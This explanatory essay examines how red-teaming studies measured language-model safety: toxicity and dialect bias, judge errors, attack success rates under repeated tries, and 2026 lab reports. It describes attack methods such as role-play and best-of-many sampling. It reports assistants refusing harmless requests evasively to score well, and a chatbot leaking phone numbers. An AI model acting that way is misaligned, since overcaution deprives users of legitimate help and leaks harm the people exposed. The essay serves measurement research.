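Once developers train a model to lower its toxicity score, the classifier's errors affect the model itself. Hartmann and colleagues describe how filtering training data with Perspective disproportionately removes African American English, writing by and about LGBTQ people, and reclaimed slurs, which makes the model worse at understanding and producing such language.

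Researchers can measure this loss with perplexity, which shows how badly a model predicts a text:

perplexity = e^(average of −log(probability that the model gave each token))

Lower perplexity is better. If a model gives every token in a text a probability of 1 in 20, its perplexity on the text is 20, and it rises to 40 if the probabilities fall to 1 in 40.

Further training on non-toxic text and steering a model with a toxicity classifier while it writes both raise perplexity much more on African American English and on text that mentions minorities than on English typical of white speakers. Gehman and colleagues had tried both methods on GPT-2. The gap widens as detoxification becomes stronger, so the developers who push the toxicity score lowest harm performance on these kinds of text the most. Welbl and colleagues found a similar loss in their filtered models.

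A toxicity score cannot measure this harm, and a model that causes it may even score better. The model predicts text in an affected dialect poorly, so it may give worse answers to users who write in it. Perplexity does not directly measure the quality of answers, so a developer would also need to ask speakers of the dialect to use the model and judge its replies.

Some filtering may still be justified despite this finding, because detoxified models did write less toxic text by human standards, and members of minorities are often the targets of such text. But a developer who reports only the reduction in toxicity omits a harm that falls mainly on particular users. Reporting perplexity separately for each dialect and for texts about each group would show how much worse the model became for those users.

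### Preference models and language-model judges

Preference models learn from people's choices between replies, so they can also learn people's reactions to a dialect. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, tested this with pairs of texts in African American English and White Mainstream English, some machine-translated and some human-written. On average, the models predicted human preferences 4% less accurately for African American English. They also often gave lower scores to texts closer to that dialect.

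The second result matters more for measuring attacks, because a consistently lower score does not cancel out over thousands of replies, while the noise from a loss of accuracy partly does. Suppose a preference model scores a reply 0.4 points lower when it is in African American English. By the formula that links scores to choices, the model then predicts that people would prefer the other version 60% of the time, although the two mean the same. If the reply is the lowest-scoring one in its conversation, the attack also looks up to 0.4 points more successful.

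It is unclear how far this applies to Anthropic's harmlessness scores. General preference models score helpfulness and style as well as safety, so text in a dialect may score low for its style rather than for harmfulness. Anthropic's assistants also probably wrote mostly in standard English. But the preference model's input was the whole conversation, so the attacker's dialect could have affected the score of a reply in standard English. Researchers could test this by rewriting only the attacker's messages in a different dialect and checking whether the scores of the assistant's unchanged replies changed.

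Language models that judge harmful speech can have similar faults. USC Viterbi reports that the Southern California research led to a follow-up paper on bias in language models' judgments of gender-queer speech. A language-model judge does have the advantage over Perspective that a developer can tell it who is speaking and what counts as harm. Hartmann and colleagues point out that safety classifiers such as Llama Guard take their definition of harm from a written policy. An instruction to accept reclaimed slurs and mock insults might prevent some false alarms, but the verdict would then depend on whoever wrote the policy, and an attacker could pretend to belong to a group to get hateful text past the judge.

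### What a test on the early data would need

None of these studies measured error rates by group or dialect on the replies that early red teams collected. Welbl and colleagues came closest, finding that the word "gay" was common in the continuations by their most heavily filtered model that Perspective flagged. This is strong evidence that the fault affected toxicity scores for model-written text, but it does not give the false positive rate for texts about gay people, because it leaves out harmless texts that contained the word and were not flagged.

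The evidence from comments also covers several versions of Perspective, whose error rates may differ. Dixon and colleagues tested a research model from 2017, and the *HateCheck* results date from December 2020, around the time of the early language model studies.

The offensive-reply classifier from Facebook is easier to examine, since Srivastava and colleagues could still use it in 2023. Swapping group names in safe replies from the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue data would show how identity terms affect its output. Testing dialects would require speakers of each to rewrite the replies and confirm that the tone stayed the same. Comparing original and changed replies takes fewer labels than comparing separate samples, because each reply serves as its own control. People should still read the changed versions, since a harmless joke about lawyers may become offensive when it names an ethnic group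 instead.

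## What the measures counted as a failure and what they missed

An error rate describes how a judge handles replies that somebody has already collected. If no attacker tries to provoke a certain fault, there are no replies to misjudge, and even a perfect judge will leave that fault out of the results. Ignoring false alarms, the number of failures of each kind that a red team records is

recorded failures = attempts × share that succeed × share of successes that the judge catches

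Suppose attackers try 300 times to make a chatbot insult someone and five times to make it write a malicious program. They succeed 20% of the time with insults and 80% of the time with programs, and the judge detects 80% of the insults but half of the programs. The red team will record 48 insults and two malicious programs. A developer who starts with the most common failure will therefore work on insults, although the chatbot is four times as likely to fail when someone asks for a malicious program.

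### What the attackers tried to get

Anthropic's instruction to draw out "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things" and its closing question about making the assistant say something bad are both about what the assistant says, so they suggest an insult more readily than a computer program or a leaked address.

To find out what the attackers had gone after, Ganguli and colleagues had reviewers tag 1,000 transcripts by topic, half from the largest prompted model and half from the largest RLHF model. Each reviewer could give a transcript up to two of 20 tags. The researchers had based the list on published catalogues of harms, the moderation guidelines of internet companies, and their own reading of the 100 most harmful conversations. The five most common tags were:

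- discrimination and injustice
- hate speech and offensive language
- violence and incitement
- non-violent unethical behaviour, such as lying and cheating
- bullying and harassment

Four of the five tags concern hostility towards people, as one would expect from the instructions. But the tags describe what attackers wanted, so a common tag does not mean the assistant was especially prone to that harm.

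Child abuse, self-harm, sexual exploitation, terrorism and animal abuse were among the less common topics. Anthropic encouraged attackers to choose only subjects they could tolerate, and reviewers could preview a disturbing transcript and skip it. These protections for workers were sensible, but they probably made the worst subjects rarer in the data. A success rate based on few transcripts is also very uncertain. If five of ten attacks succeed, the true rate could be anywhere from about a quarter to three quarters.

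Among the five most common topics, attacks that sought non-violent unethical behaviour succeeded relatively often. The researchers suggest that these attacks may be subtler. In an invented example, an attacker politely asks for a message to an employer about a funeral that never took place. The reply would contain no rude words, so Perspective would probably give it a toxicity score near zero. If a toxicity classifier had been the only measure, this topic might have looked like one of the assistant's safest.

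On a map of the whole dataset that placed similar transcripts close together, requests for advice on committing violence also seemed to succeed more often than attempts to draw out offensive language. The assistants may therefore have been better at avoiding offensive language than at refusing to help with violence. Attackers' ratings could also have produced some of this difference, because an attacker seeking advice may count any advice as a success, while one seeking a slur knows exactly whether it appeared.

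Reviewers also used the tag "Other" often, which shows that the 20 topics did not cover everything the attackers thought of. The attacks had gaps too, since the researchers saw none that asked for a harmful program, even though Anthropic's models had learned partly from Python code. The researchers chose not to mention this possibility in the instructions because they wanted to leave room for creativity. They think attackers with more technical expertise might have tried it.

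The same researchers found another kind of attack, asking the assistant to play a character, only when they informally tested the models themselves. They also compared their results with OpenAI's red teaming of the image generator DALL·E 2, which used experts recruited from particular fields. That exercise covered copyright and trademark problems, which the Anthropic researchers had neither found nor considered.

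One remedy would be to give attackers a list of harms to work through. Ganguli and colleagues suggest combining such a list with open-ended attacks, since people find harms that a list leaves out. Their "Other" tag supports this. A list would have led to more attempts to elicit malicious code, but it would not have helped a crowdworker who cannot program to judge the result.

### Harms that had their own detector

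A comparison in the DeepMind study shows the effect of changing only the measure. Perez and colleagues used their classifier to check the replies to the 500,000 zero-shot questions, then searched the same replies for text copied from the training data. A reply counted as a leak if it shared 13 consecutive words with a training document, regardless of capital letters or missing punctuation.

This search found 1,709 leaks, or about 0.3% of the replies. The printed examples include a motivational saying, a poem by Emily Dickinson and a list of favourite books that matches a blogger's. An offensiveness classifier is not designed to flag any of these. In 821 cases the copied words appeared only once in the training data, so the chatbot could repeat even text that was not widely quoted. The researchers searched the same questions and replies as before, and would have missed these leaks if they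 had used only their first detector.

To look for contact details, the researchers changed both the questions and the detector. The attacking model wrote 100,000 questions each for phone numbers, home addresses, email addresses and US Social Security numbers. The researchers then searched the replies for anything in the right format, using a different text pattern for each kind of information.

| Information | Replies with a match | Different items | Items also in the training data |
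|---|---|---|---|
| Phone numbers | 3,206 | 2,790 | 479 |
| Email addresses | 11,683 | 5,696 | 749 |
| Social Security numbers | 1,006 | 825 | 32 |

Only one reply matched the pattern for home addresses, and that address was apparently invented. The researchers concluded that the chatbot was at low risk of giving out valid home addresses. That conclusion depends on how well the pattern detects addresses, which take many more forms than Social Security numbers do.

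Pattern matching also produces errors, because it detects a format rather than a harm. Of the 32 Social Security numbers in the training data, 31 appeared to be fake, such as 123-45-6789, and one was potentially real. Counting every match would have given 1,006 failures, although the chatbot might have revealed only one person's number.

Even a real phone number can be harmless. About 200 of the 479 numbers belonged to helplines, including ones for suicide prevention and poison control. Giving a suicide helpline to someone in distress is a good reply, but the chatbot also gave helpline numbers in the wrong context and offered a hospital's number as its own, which could send needless calls to an important service. Pattern matching cannot distinguish these cases, so a person or another classifier has to assess the conversation.

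Perez and colleagues searched the chatbot's training data to tell invented phone numbers from memorised ones. Outsiders could not have repeated this part of the analysis, because usually only a developer can search that data.

Anthropic's attackers also tried to obtain private information, in a cluster of 916 attacks. The researchers wrote a text pattern to find addresses, phone numbers, identity numbers and similar details, and used it to remove possible personal information before publishing the data. They could also have used it to count possible leaks in every conversation, but they reported no such count and measured success only by the attackers' ratings and the harmlessness scores.

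A harm without a detector goes uncounted even when it occurs in the collected replies. Perez and colleagues make the same point about their own method: "A red team classifier for hate speech will not detect misinformation". They suggest training one classifier to detect many harms and surveying broadly what could go wrong. A broader classifier would help with harms that a reader can recognise in the reply, but not with copied text, which a reader can identify only by comparing it with the source.

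Human judges can also miss misinformation. In the first of two 2022 papers on training Anthropic's assistants, Bai and colleagues report that crowdworkers judging helpfulness often preferred replies with web links that did not work. The researchers had told the workers that lying isn't helpful, but did not expect them to check many facts. These choices became training data, so a preference model could learn to score a reply higher because of an invented link, which is worse than missing the fault.

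The attackers and Anthropic's researchers may not have known enough to check instructions for making weapons or drugs. The preference model was not an independent check, because it had learned from the same attackers' choices. A high success rate for such requests would show that the assistant often answered them, but only an expert could tell whether the answers would have helped anyone make a bomb.

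### Replies that say nothing

A refusal contains no insult, private information or dangerous advice. A toxicity classifier scores it near zero, an attacker will usually rate the attack a failure, and a preference model trained on harmlessness gives it a high score. Bai and colleagues write that replying "I can't answer that" is probably enough to score very well on red-teaming prompts. To do this, a model only has to recognise harmful requests, which they expect to be easier to learn than being helpful.

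Red teaming that uses only hostile messages does not penalize a model for refusing harmless requests. An assistant that refused every message containing the word "kill" would do well against attackers who ask about murder, but it would also refuse to help a gardener kill weeds or a programmer kill a frozen process. Tests for needless refusals became common only later.

Anthropic's way of collecting data made the problem worse, because each conversation continued from the reply that the attacker had picked as more harmful. Bai and colleagues explain that, after the first turn, their models had no examples of sophisticated responses to harmful requests, so the models mostly learned what to avoid. The researchers would have liked an assistant, which they informally called a "hostage negotiator", that explains why a request is harmful and perhaps tries to talk the user out of it.

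Reversing the question was not an easy fix. In early versions of the experiment, workers were sometimes confused when they had to provoke harm and also pick the least harmful reply, and this often led to errors in the data. The researchers partly solved the problem by training the assistants on a larger share of ordinary requests for help.

The same tension complicates the strong results of rejection sampling. Ganguli and colleagues suspected that evasion explained these results, but this was an impression from reading, not a count of evasive replies. The 1,000 tagged transcripts can't be used to check it because none came from a rejection sampling model. Someone could still sample the published attacks, label each reply as a refusal, a change of subject or a real answer, and work out how much of the advantage came from evasion.

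Evasion is sometimes appropriate. An assistant should refuse to explain how to make a nerve agent, and a high harmlessness score for that refusal is correct. It was also reasonable for the filtered BlenderBot, a chatbot meant for casual conversation, to change the subject. But a high harmlessness score does not show that an assistant handles difficult subjects well, because it may only be avoiding them.

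### New instructions for the raters

Anthropic changed its approach before the end of 2022. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) attributes the evasiveness of the company's earlier assistants to crowdworkers rewarding evasive replies to harmful messages. After an objectionable question, such an assistant could keep giving evasive answers for the rest of the conversation, which would have looked like excellent resistance to attack on the measures then in use.

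The paper introduced a training method that replaces people's choices about harm with written principles. A language model criticises and rewrites its own replies according to these principles, and the researchers train a new model on the rewritten replies. A model then applies the principles to choose the less harmful of two replies. The researchers use these choices, together with people's choices about helpfulness, to train a preference model for reinforcement learning.

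The researchers also changed how people judged the finished assistants. When two replies were equally harmless, raters now had to prefer the one that engaged with the question and explained its objections. The researchers turned the raters' choices into Elo ratings, in which a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of comparisons.

An instruction like this can reverse a ranking. Suppose that two assistants answer the same 100 hostile questions. The first refuses every time, while the second gives 40 harmful replies and 60 thoughtful, harmless ones. If raters consider only harm and choose at random when both replies are harmless, the results are:

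| Instruction to raters | Refusing assistant preferred | Second assistant preferred | Refusing assistant's Elo lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the less harmful reply | 70 | 30 | 147 |
| If both are harmless, choose the less evasive one | 40 | 60 | −70 |

Under the second instruction, the assistant that gave 40 harmful replies gets the higher "harmlessness" rating, because the rating now measures a mixture of harmlessness and quality.

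Assistants trained for both helpfulness and harmlessness still came out as less harmful than those trained only to be helpful, but the gap was much smaller than in the earlier paper. Bai and colleagues attribute this to the new instruction. They had also hired raters through a different company and improved the underlying language models, so the instruction may not explain the whole difference.

The harmlessness ratings of the assistant trained with human feedback on both goals fell in the later stages of training. Someone who saw only these ratings would think that training had made the assistant more dangerous. The researchers suspect that it was becoming more evasive and that raters were marking it down for this. A second measure in the same paper, which they call an absolute harmfulness score, showed the same kind of assistant becoming steadily less harmful. The two results are compatible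 if the assistant was learning to refuse more.

The absolute score comes from a language model trained to predict attackers' own success ratings from the full conversation. The researchers applied it to 256 replies to each of 64 hand-picked red-team prompts. This gives a precise average for those prompts but no information about other subjects. The score is called "absolute" because it does not compare two replies, but it still imitates the judgments of people who applied their own standards, so the researchers warn that it may be poorly calibrated. It is also unreliable for technical answers that the attackers could not judge well.

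According to the researchers, the assistants trained on written principles were virtually never evasive, and raters found them less harmful than the earlier assistants. Part of that advantage could come from the instruction telling raters to prefer the engaged style that the new method aimed to produce. But the absolute harmfulness score, which did not depend on that instruction, also fell during their training. So harm probably did decrease, although the comparisons may overstate the advantage over the earlier assistants.

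The new method also produced stock replies. Assistants trained for too long could be overly harsh, or could add reassurances such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most answers to hostile prompts. Like the earlier refusals, these phrases may have earned good scores in training without improving the answers.

### Counting breaches of named rules

For Sparrow, a chatbot from September 2022, DeepMind broke the requirements for good dialogue into rules in ordinary language and asked raters about each rule separately. DeepMind (2022) reports that Sparrow broke the rules 8% of the time when people tried to trick it into doing so, and that DeepMind's original dialogue model broke them roughly three times as often.

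Asking raters whether a chatbot broke a specific rule is more useful to a developer than asking attackers for a general rating of success. A developer has to read a transcript rated 4 to learn what went wrong, but if a rater reports that the chatbot broke a rule against threats, the developer knows what to look for and can count failures of each kind. The rule also stays the same when the attackers change, although raters may still disagree about whether a reply breaks it.

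Rules alone do not solve the problem of evasion, because a chatbot that says nothing breaks no rule against threats, insults or dangerous advice and could have a breach rate close to zero. Sparrow's developers also checked how useful its answers were. Raters preferred it more often than simpler versions, and judged that it gave a plausible answer supported by evidence to 78% of factual questions. A chatbot that refused everything would have failed both tests, so these results make the 8% breach rate more credible.

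The list of rules also limits what raters can record. If no rule mentions malicious code, a reply containing it counts as a breach only if it breaks another rule. Open-ended ratings at least let attackers report harms the researchers had not thought of.

Written rules also give more power to the people who write them. Bai and colleagues admit that they chose their principles in a fairly ad hoc way for research, and say that a wider group of people should revise them. Outsiders can read a written principle and object to it, which they can hardly do with the tens of thousands of separate choices used to train a preference model.

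### The case for the early studies

The researchers acknowledged many of these gaps. Anthropic warns users in its documentation not to assume that its attacks cover all possible harms, and Ganguli and colleagues name several omissions, including code. They also note that they tested only an assistant, whereas developers build language models into other products, such as autocomplete and recommendation systems. Perez and colleagues present their method as a way to find many failures alongside manual testing, and warn against treating it as exhaustive. When no test question produces a harmful reply, they claim only that the risk is low for questions like the ones they tested.

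These warnings show that the researchers did not claim complete coverage. However, a general warning does not help readers much, because they still do not know where the gaps are or how large they might be. Anthropic's remark about code is more useful, since another team can act on it.

It also made sense to begin with offensive speech, because Microsoft's Tay had failed publicly in this way and researchers had labelled data for detecting it. But Tay also shows the risk of testing only for expected abuses. Microsoft's Peter Lee, whom Perez and colleagues quote, wrote that the company had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had made "a critical oversight for this specific attack".

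The best defence of these measures is that even an incomplete search can find faults to fix, because a single real example proves a fault whatever the success rate. If a chatbot gives a stranger's mobile number as its own, it has a privacy problem, even if the detector missed a hundred similar replies or nobody looked for malicious code. DeepMind's developers could act on that example at once, and suggested blocking phone numbers that are rare in the training data.

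This defence covers only examples that somebody has checked, not unread flags from a classifier or claims that one assistant is safer than another. An assistant can improve on every harm that a red team counts while getting worse at something else, as some of Anthropic's did when they became less harmful but more evasive. Even genuine examples of an assistant's remaining faults would not reveal that trade-off.

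### The judge or the choice of harms

Rescoring the same conversations with a different measure can show why a failure was missed. If the new measure detects the failure, the original measure was at fault. But if the failure is absent from the conversations because nobody tried to provoke it, the cause lies in the instructions, the choice of attackers or the harms the researchers had in mind.

| Gap | Could a new judge find it in the same conversations? | Main cause |
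|---|---|---|
| Copied training text in the DeepMind chatbot's replies | Yes, a text search did | Measure |
| Accuracy of answers about weapons and drugs | Yes, with expert reviewers | Measure |
| Evasive replies to hostile questions | Yes, by labelling the replies | Measure |
| Refusals of ordinary, harmless requests | Hardly, because attackers rarely made such requests | Choice of questions |
| Malicious code from Anthropic's assistants | No | Instructions and choice of attackers |
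| Role-play attacks on Anthropic's assistants | No | Instructions and choice of attackers |

Gaps caused by the measures are easier to close than the others, if the developer has kept the model's replies. Researchers can run a new detector over old conversations or pay experts to read a sample. Closing the other gaps requires new attacks on the same model, which may no longer be available.

The two causes are harder to separate when the measure also guides the attacker. The pay of Anthropic's crowdworkers did not depend on their ratings, so the rating did not push them strongly towards any one harm. Perez and colleagues trained their attacker by reinforcement learning, using an offensiveness classifier for the reward. A reply that revealed a phone number or a copied poem would earn almost no reward, so training did not encourage questions that might produce one. Because the choice of classifier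 also determined which questions the attacker generated, running a second detector over the replies would show only the leaks that those questions happened to produce.

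## When attack success rates can be compared

If a red team's attacks succeed 65% of the time against one chatbot and 40% of the time against another, those rates describe only the attacks the team made, as scored by its judge. The claim that the first chatbot is less safe also covers attacks that nobody has made. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this inference to the one drawn from a medical trial. If 65% of patients on a new drug and 40% of those on the standard treatment are alive after three years, the trial gives doctors only an estimate of what will happen to future patients. An attack success rate similarly estimates the chance that a certain kind of attack on a certain system will succeed.

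### Two conditions for a comparison

A researcher needs a threat model to say exactly what an attack success rate estimates. Chouldechova and colleagues define a threat model as a success criterion, a distribution of goals and a set of conditions. The success criterion says which replies count as harmful, and a real judge only approximates it. The distribution of goals says which harmful requests attackers make and how often. The conditions cover what attackers know and what resources they have. For example, a threat model might describe people who want help with fraud, see only the chatbot's replies and have ten tries each. An attack would then succeed if it produced a reply that would help them deceive a real victim.

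Comparing two attack success rates supports a conclusion about safety if the quantities they estimate are worth comparing (conceptual coherence) and each rate measures its quantity accurately (measurement validity). A drug trial, for example, would lack conceptual coherence if it compared three-year survival on the standard treatment with two-year survival on the new drug. Enrolling more patients would not fix this, because a larger sample only reduces random error.

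Validity depends on the requests as well as on the judge. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a study by Chu and colleagues that used 160 test requests meant to violate AI companies' usage policies. Some asked for tips on using adult dating apps or about how adult websites charge subscribers. Of the ten requests about politics, answering one would clearly have broken OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. The test counts an answer to an acceptable request as a successful attack, even though the answer breaks no policy.

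### Different numbers of tries

A 2023 comparison of two attack methods on Meta's Llama 2 reported success rates of 89% and 31%. For the method with 89%, the researchers had drawn 392 replies to each request and judged the one that a scoring model rated most harmful. For the other, they had drawn a single reply. If each try has a 1% chance of success, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in 392 tries is

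1 − 0.99^392 ≈ 98%

An attack that fails 99 times out of 100 can appear almost perfect. Chouldechova and colleagues conclude that the two rates measure different things and that comparing them does not show which method works better.

Extra tries raise the success rate even without an attack method. The same researchers sent Chu's 160 requests, unchanged, to a small version of Llama 2, 50 times each, at a setting that makes replies vary widely. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as a success. In the original study, unchanged requests had succeeded 31% of the time with one try, and the best of 17 attack methods had reached 88% with about 50 tries. The two studies used different judges, so the 83% and 88% are only roughly comparable, but much of the best method's apparent advantage may have come from the extra tries.

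*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect at an ordinary setting. The researchers' language-model judge found no successes when they sent Llama 2 each of 50 harmful requests once, but when they sent each request 100 times, it found at least one success for half of the requests. The researchers also read the replies themselves and put the figure at about 42%. This was an informal check of one small model, but it shows that a single refusal is weak evidence of safety.

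As with RealToxicityPrompts, the success rate over many tries depends on how the risk varies between requests, so researchers cannot calculate it from the rate for one try. Nguyen and colleagues recommend reporting success rates for several numbers of tries. In their tests, one attack method had a success rate of 64% and another had 32%. After they changed the number of replies allowed and how one of the methods searched, the first method's rate was 16% and the second's was 66%.

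### Equal accuracy, unequal errors

Even if two rates estimate comparable quantities, the judge may make different mistakes on each system. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks on systems A and B both truly succeed 50% of the time, and the judge is right about 80% of each system's replies. It nevertheless reports success rates of 46% and 60%. With 1,000 replies from each system, those figures imply the following verdicts:

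| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies flagged, out of 500 | 380 | 450 |
| Harmless replies flagged, out of 500 | 80 | 150 |
| Correct verdicts | 800 | 800 |
| Observed success rate | 46% | 60% |

The judge misses more harmful replies from A and wrongly flags more harmless replies from B, so B looks less safe. Reporting the judge's true and false positive rates for each system would reveal the problem, but reporting only its accuracy would not, because its accuracy is the same for both. With those true and false positive rates, the formula for correcting an observed rate would give 50% for both systems.

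Real judges make such errors. Chouldechova and colleagues cite work by Andriushchenko and colleagues in which two judges often mistook a particular kind of safe reply from Anthropic's Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made this mistake with other models. In the same work, Claude Haiku looked safer than Claude 3.5 Sonnet under a rule-based judge, with attack success rates of 24% and 40%, but less safe under a ChatGPT judge, with rates of 64% and 36%.

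Repeated tries magnify false alarms, as they did with RealToxicityPrompts. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies and its errors are independent, 392 tries would give a measured success rate of about 98% for a model that never wrote anything harmful.

### The early figures side by side

Three success rates from 2022 invite comparison, but they describe very different tests.

| | 3.7% | 11.7% | About 35% |
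|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | A language model writing questions without examples | People who had written their questions for other chatbots | Crowdworkers responding to the assistant in front of them |
| Target | DeepMind's chatbot | DeepMind's chatbot | Twelve Anthropic models |
| Unit counted | One reply | One reply | One conversation |
| Judge | Offensive-reply classifier | Offensive-reply classifier | The attacker |

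The 3.7% and 11.7% rates are the closest to being comparable, since they come from the same chatbot and classifier. Their margins of random error are small, at about 0.05 and 1.2 percentage points. But the human attackers' questions were much more often offensive, and the classifier read each reply together with the question, so its false positive rate may have differed between the two sets. The gap shows that one set of questions drew more flagged replies, but it is weak evidence about whether people or language models are better attackers.

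Neither the 3.7% nor the 11.7% can be compared with the 35%. Counting conversations instead of replies is enough to change the order. An Anthropic attacker saw two replies per turn, or eight in a four-turn conversation. If each reply had an independent 3.7% chance of being flagged, 26% of these conversations would contain at least one flagged reply, and at 11.7%, 63% would. These rates fall on either side of 35%, and the differences in goals, models and judges remain. The published percentages therefore cannot show whether DeepMind's chatbot was safer than Anthropic's assistants.

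### From refusal phrases to written policies

After 2022, many researchers tested whether models would comply with fixed lists of harmful requests. The simplest method searched each reply for phrases such as "I cannot help" and counted a success if it found none. It could therefore count a reply as a success even when the model had misunderstood the request. For one family of attacks, Nguyen and colleagues measured a success rate of 96.0% by searching for refusal phrases, 62.7% with a trained classifier and 2.7% with a language model that graded the answers. Of the 50 replies they read, 31 only repeated the request.

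Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) found in *HarmBench* that the permitted length of a reply could change the attack success rate measured by phrase matching by up to 30%, presumably because a longer reply has more room for a refusal phrase. They trained a version of Llama 2 as the judge instead. It counts an attack as successful if the model clearly tried to do what the attacker wanted, so a program for secretly recording keystrokes counts even if it does not run. This rule prevents a model's lack of skill from being mistaken for safety. They also tested judges on awkward cases, such as replies that refuse at first and then comply, and many earlier classifiers did badly.

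Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, wanted to measure how much a reply would help someone with harmful aims. Their judge is a language model with written instructions. It decides whether the reply is a refusal, then rates from 1 to 5 how specific and how convincing it is. After both ratings are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the score is

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) ÷ 2

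where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. An answer rated 2 for being specific and 4 for being convincing gets (0.25 + 0.75) ÷ 2, or 0.5. A willing but hopelessly vague answer could count as a success under the *HarmBench* rule and still score close to 0 here. Both rules are reasonable, but success rates based on them estimate different quantities. Neither judge checks whether instructions work, so a convincing but useless recipe could get a high score from both.

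To test the judges, Souly and colleagues had five people rate replies and took the median rating of each, for 1,361 replies in all. On a scale from 0 to 1, the judges compared with people as follows:

| Judge | Average score minus human score | Correlation with people's ranking of attack methods |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrases | +0.484 | −0.394 |
| OpenAI's Moderation service | −0.161 | −0.103 |
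| Classifier by Mazeika and colleagues | +0.013 | 0.819 |
| Language model with written instructions | +0.012 | 0.846 |
| Smaller model trained on that judge's scores | −0.023 | 0.900 |

Counting an attack as successful whenever the answer contained no refusal phrase greatly overstated success and tended to rank attack methods in the wrong order. Souly and colleagues also found that methods that got past a model's safety training often made its answers worse, so an attack could succeed by this measure and still produce nothing useful.

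Researchers also use guard models as judges, which are safety classifiers, such as Meta's Llama Guard, that apply a written policy. In *MultiBreak* (2026), Llama Guard marked many harmless answers as unsafe. A GPT judge made that mistake far less often but agreed with people less often overall. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), Llama Guard matched human labels on 102 of 132 replies and GPT-4o on 103. Both rates are close to the 80% accuracy in the example of systems A and B, but the researchers deliberately included many disputed replies, so accuracy on ordinary replies may be higher.

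### Audits of the newer judges

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four safety judges with 6,642 human labels and found that the judges did only slightly better than chance on average. People had labelled only replies that another judge had already flagged as harmful. The result therefore means that judges are poor at separating real successes from false alarms in the cases that determine the success rate. It does not mean that they are wrong about half of all replies, because the labelled set left out most plain refusals, which are easy to classify.

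The audit also found that classifier errors varied between models and attack methods. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, the *HarmBench* classifier correctly judged 45% of Llama 3.1's replies to unmodified requests and 58% of those from a larger Gemma model. In one comparison, an attack method that made up to 10,000 tries per request had the highest success rate, but its rate became the lowest when the researchers multiplied each method's rate by the share of its flagged replies that people had confirmed as harmful.

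One recommendation is to collect several flagged replies for each request instead of stopping at the first. If 30% of flags are correct and the errors are independent, one flagged reply gives a 30% chance of a real success, while five give an 83% chance that at least one is real. In practice the gain will be smaller, because a judge may misclassify every reply to the same request in the same way. Using several judges did not solve the problem, since they were sometimes almost unanimous and wrong.

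Other judges undercount harmful answers. In *The Missing Compliance Class* (Bin Safi, 2026), eight language models sorted the same 900 replies into refusals, evasions, compliant answers and gibberish. The share they labelled compliant ranged from 1.0% to 24.8%. Three small models caused most of this spread, but the other five still ranged from 12.2% to 24.8%. Human annotators using somewhat different categories put the share at about 27% on a small sample, so even the better models may have missed some harmful answers.

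On a second set of 900 replies, one small model agreed with the reference judge 78.0% of the time but labelled none of the replies compliant, while the reference judge labelled 128 compliant. Agreement was high because about 72% of the replies were refusals, so a judge that called everything a refusal would have done nearly as well. A developer who looked only at the agreement rate might trust the small model and conclude that no attack had worked. Bin Safi recommends publishing how often a judge uses each label, which takes no extra effort and would have exposed the fault.

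### What the laboratories report in 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI now test how often their models refuse harmless requests as well as how safely they answer harmful ones. Together, the two results show when a model is being evasive, a behavior that earned good scores on early measures.

Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, kept a high rate of harmless responses to single harmful requests and had one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. Anthropic also found that, on coding tasks related to cybersecurity, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones, which an attack success rate alone would not have shown.

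OpenAI's evaluations hub describes an automatic grader that checks whether replies are unsafe, with a standard set of requests, a harder "challenge" set and tests for needless refusals. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, handled difficult requests from real use and human red teaming more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol, and refused fewer harmless ones. OpenAI also reports that, in its own tests of attacks seeking help with cybercrime, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol 59%, so the share not refused fell from 41% to 8.5%. This comparison is more credible than one between laboratories because the same developer ran the same tests on both models, and small judge errors could not explain so large a drop. But the figures measure only refusals, not how harmful the remaining replies were.

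Published over-refusal rates can also seem to contradict outside tests when the two cover different kinds of requests. In June 2026, Anthropic reported very low over-refusal for Claude Fable 5 on requests related to its usage policy, users' wellbeing and bias. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes outside tests in which the model refused nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions, and about 35% of the tasks in a separate test of long assignments. In that test, Fable 5 sometimes classed science questions as biology or cybersecurity and handed the task to Claude Opus 4.8. Both sets of results can be correct, because the requests in the outside tests triggered different safeguards. A user who wants to know how often Fable 5 will refuse needs a rate measured on requests like their own.

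The same caution applies to comparisons between companies. If Anthropic reported 99% harmless responses and OpenAI 97%, the difference could come from the requests or the graders as easily as from the models. Safety tests also provide little evidence about situations they leave out. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns, in a note on its alignment tests, that seeing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

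### Which early faults remain

Later tests cover harms that the early studies missed. Anthropic's attackers had not asked for malicious code, but the 510 behaviours in *HarmBench* include cybercrime. They also include copyright violations, which *HarmBench* detects by comparing replies with stored fingerprints of protected texts. Most newer judges read the request along with the reply, so they can recognise dangerous instructions that contain no rude words. Researchers can also download an open judge and keep using the same version, which was never possible with Perspective. Mazeika and colleagues note that closed commercial judges can still change without warning.

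Attacks are still often evaluated with the same measure they were optimised against, as Mazeika and colleagues found in several papers. They recommend using a separate classifier for the final evaluation, but Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge using one language model both to guide some attacks and to judge the results. Researchers also seldom report a judge's errors separately for each model or attack method. Judges that follow written instructions can still treat dialects unequally.

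The two conditions also help in interpreting a later result that seems to contradict Anthropic's main finding from 2022, when Ganguli and colleagues reported that RLHF models became harder to attack as they grew. Mazeika and colleagues tested six families of models with between 7 and 70 billion parameters and found no link between size and resistance to attack within a family. Their models, attacks and judge were all different, so the result does not show that Anthropic's measurements were wrong, but it is good evidence against assuming that larger models are generally harder to attack.
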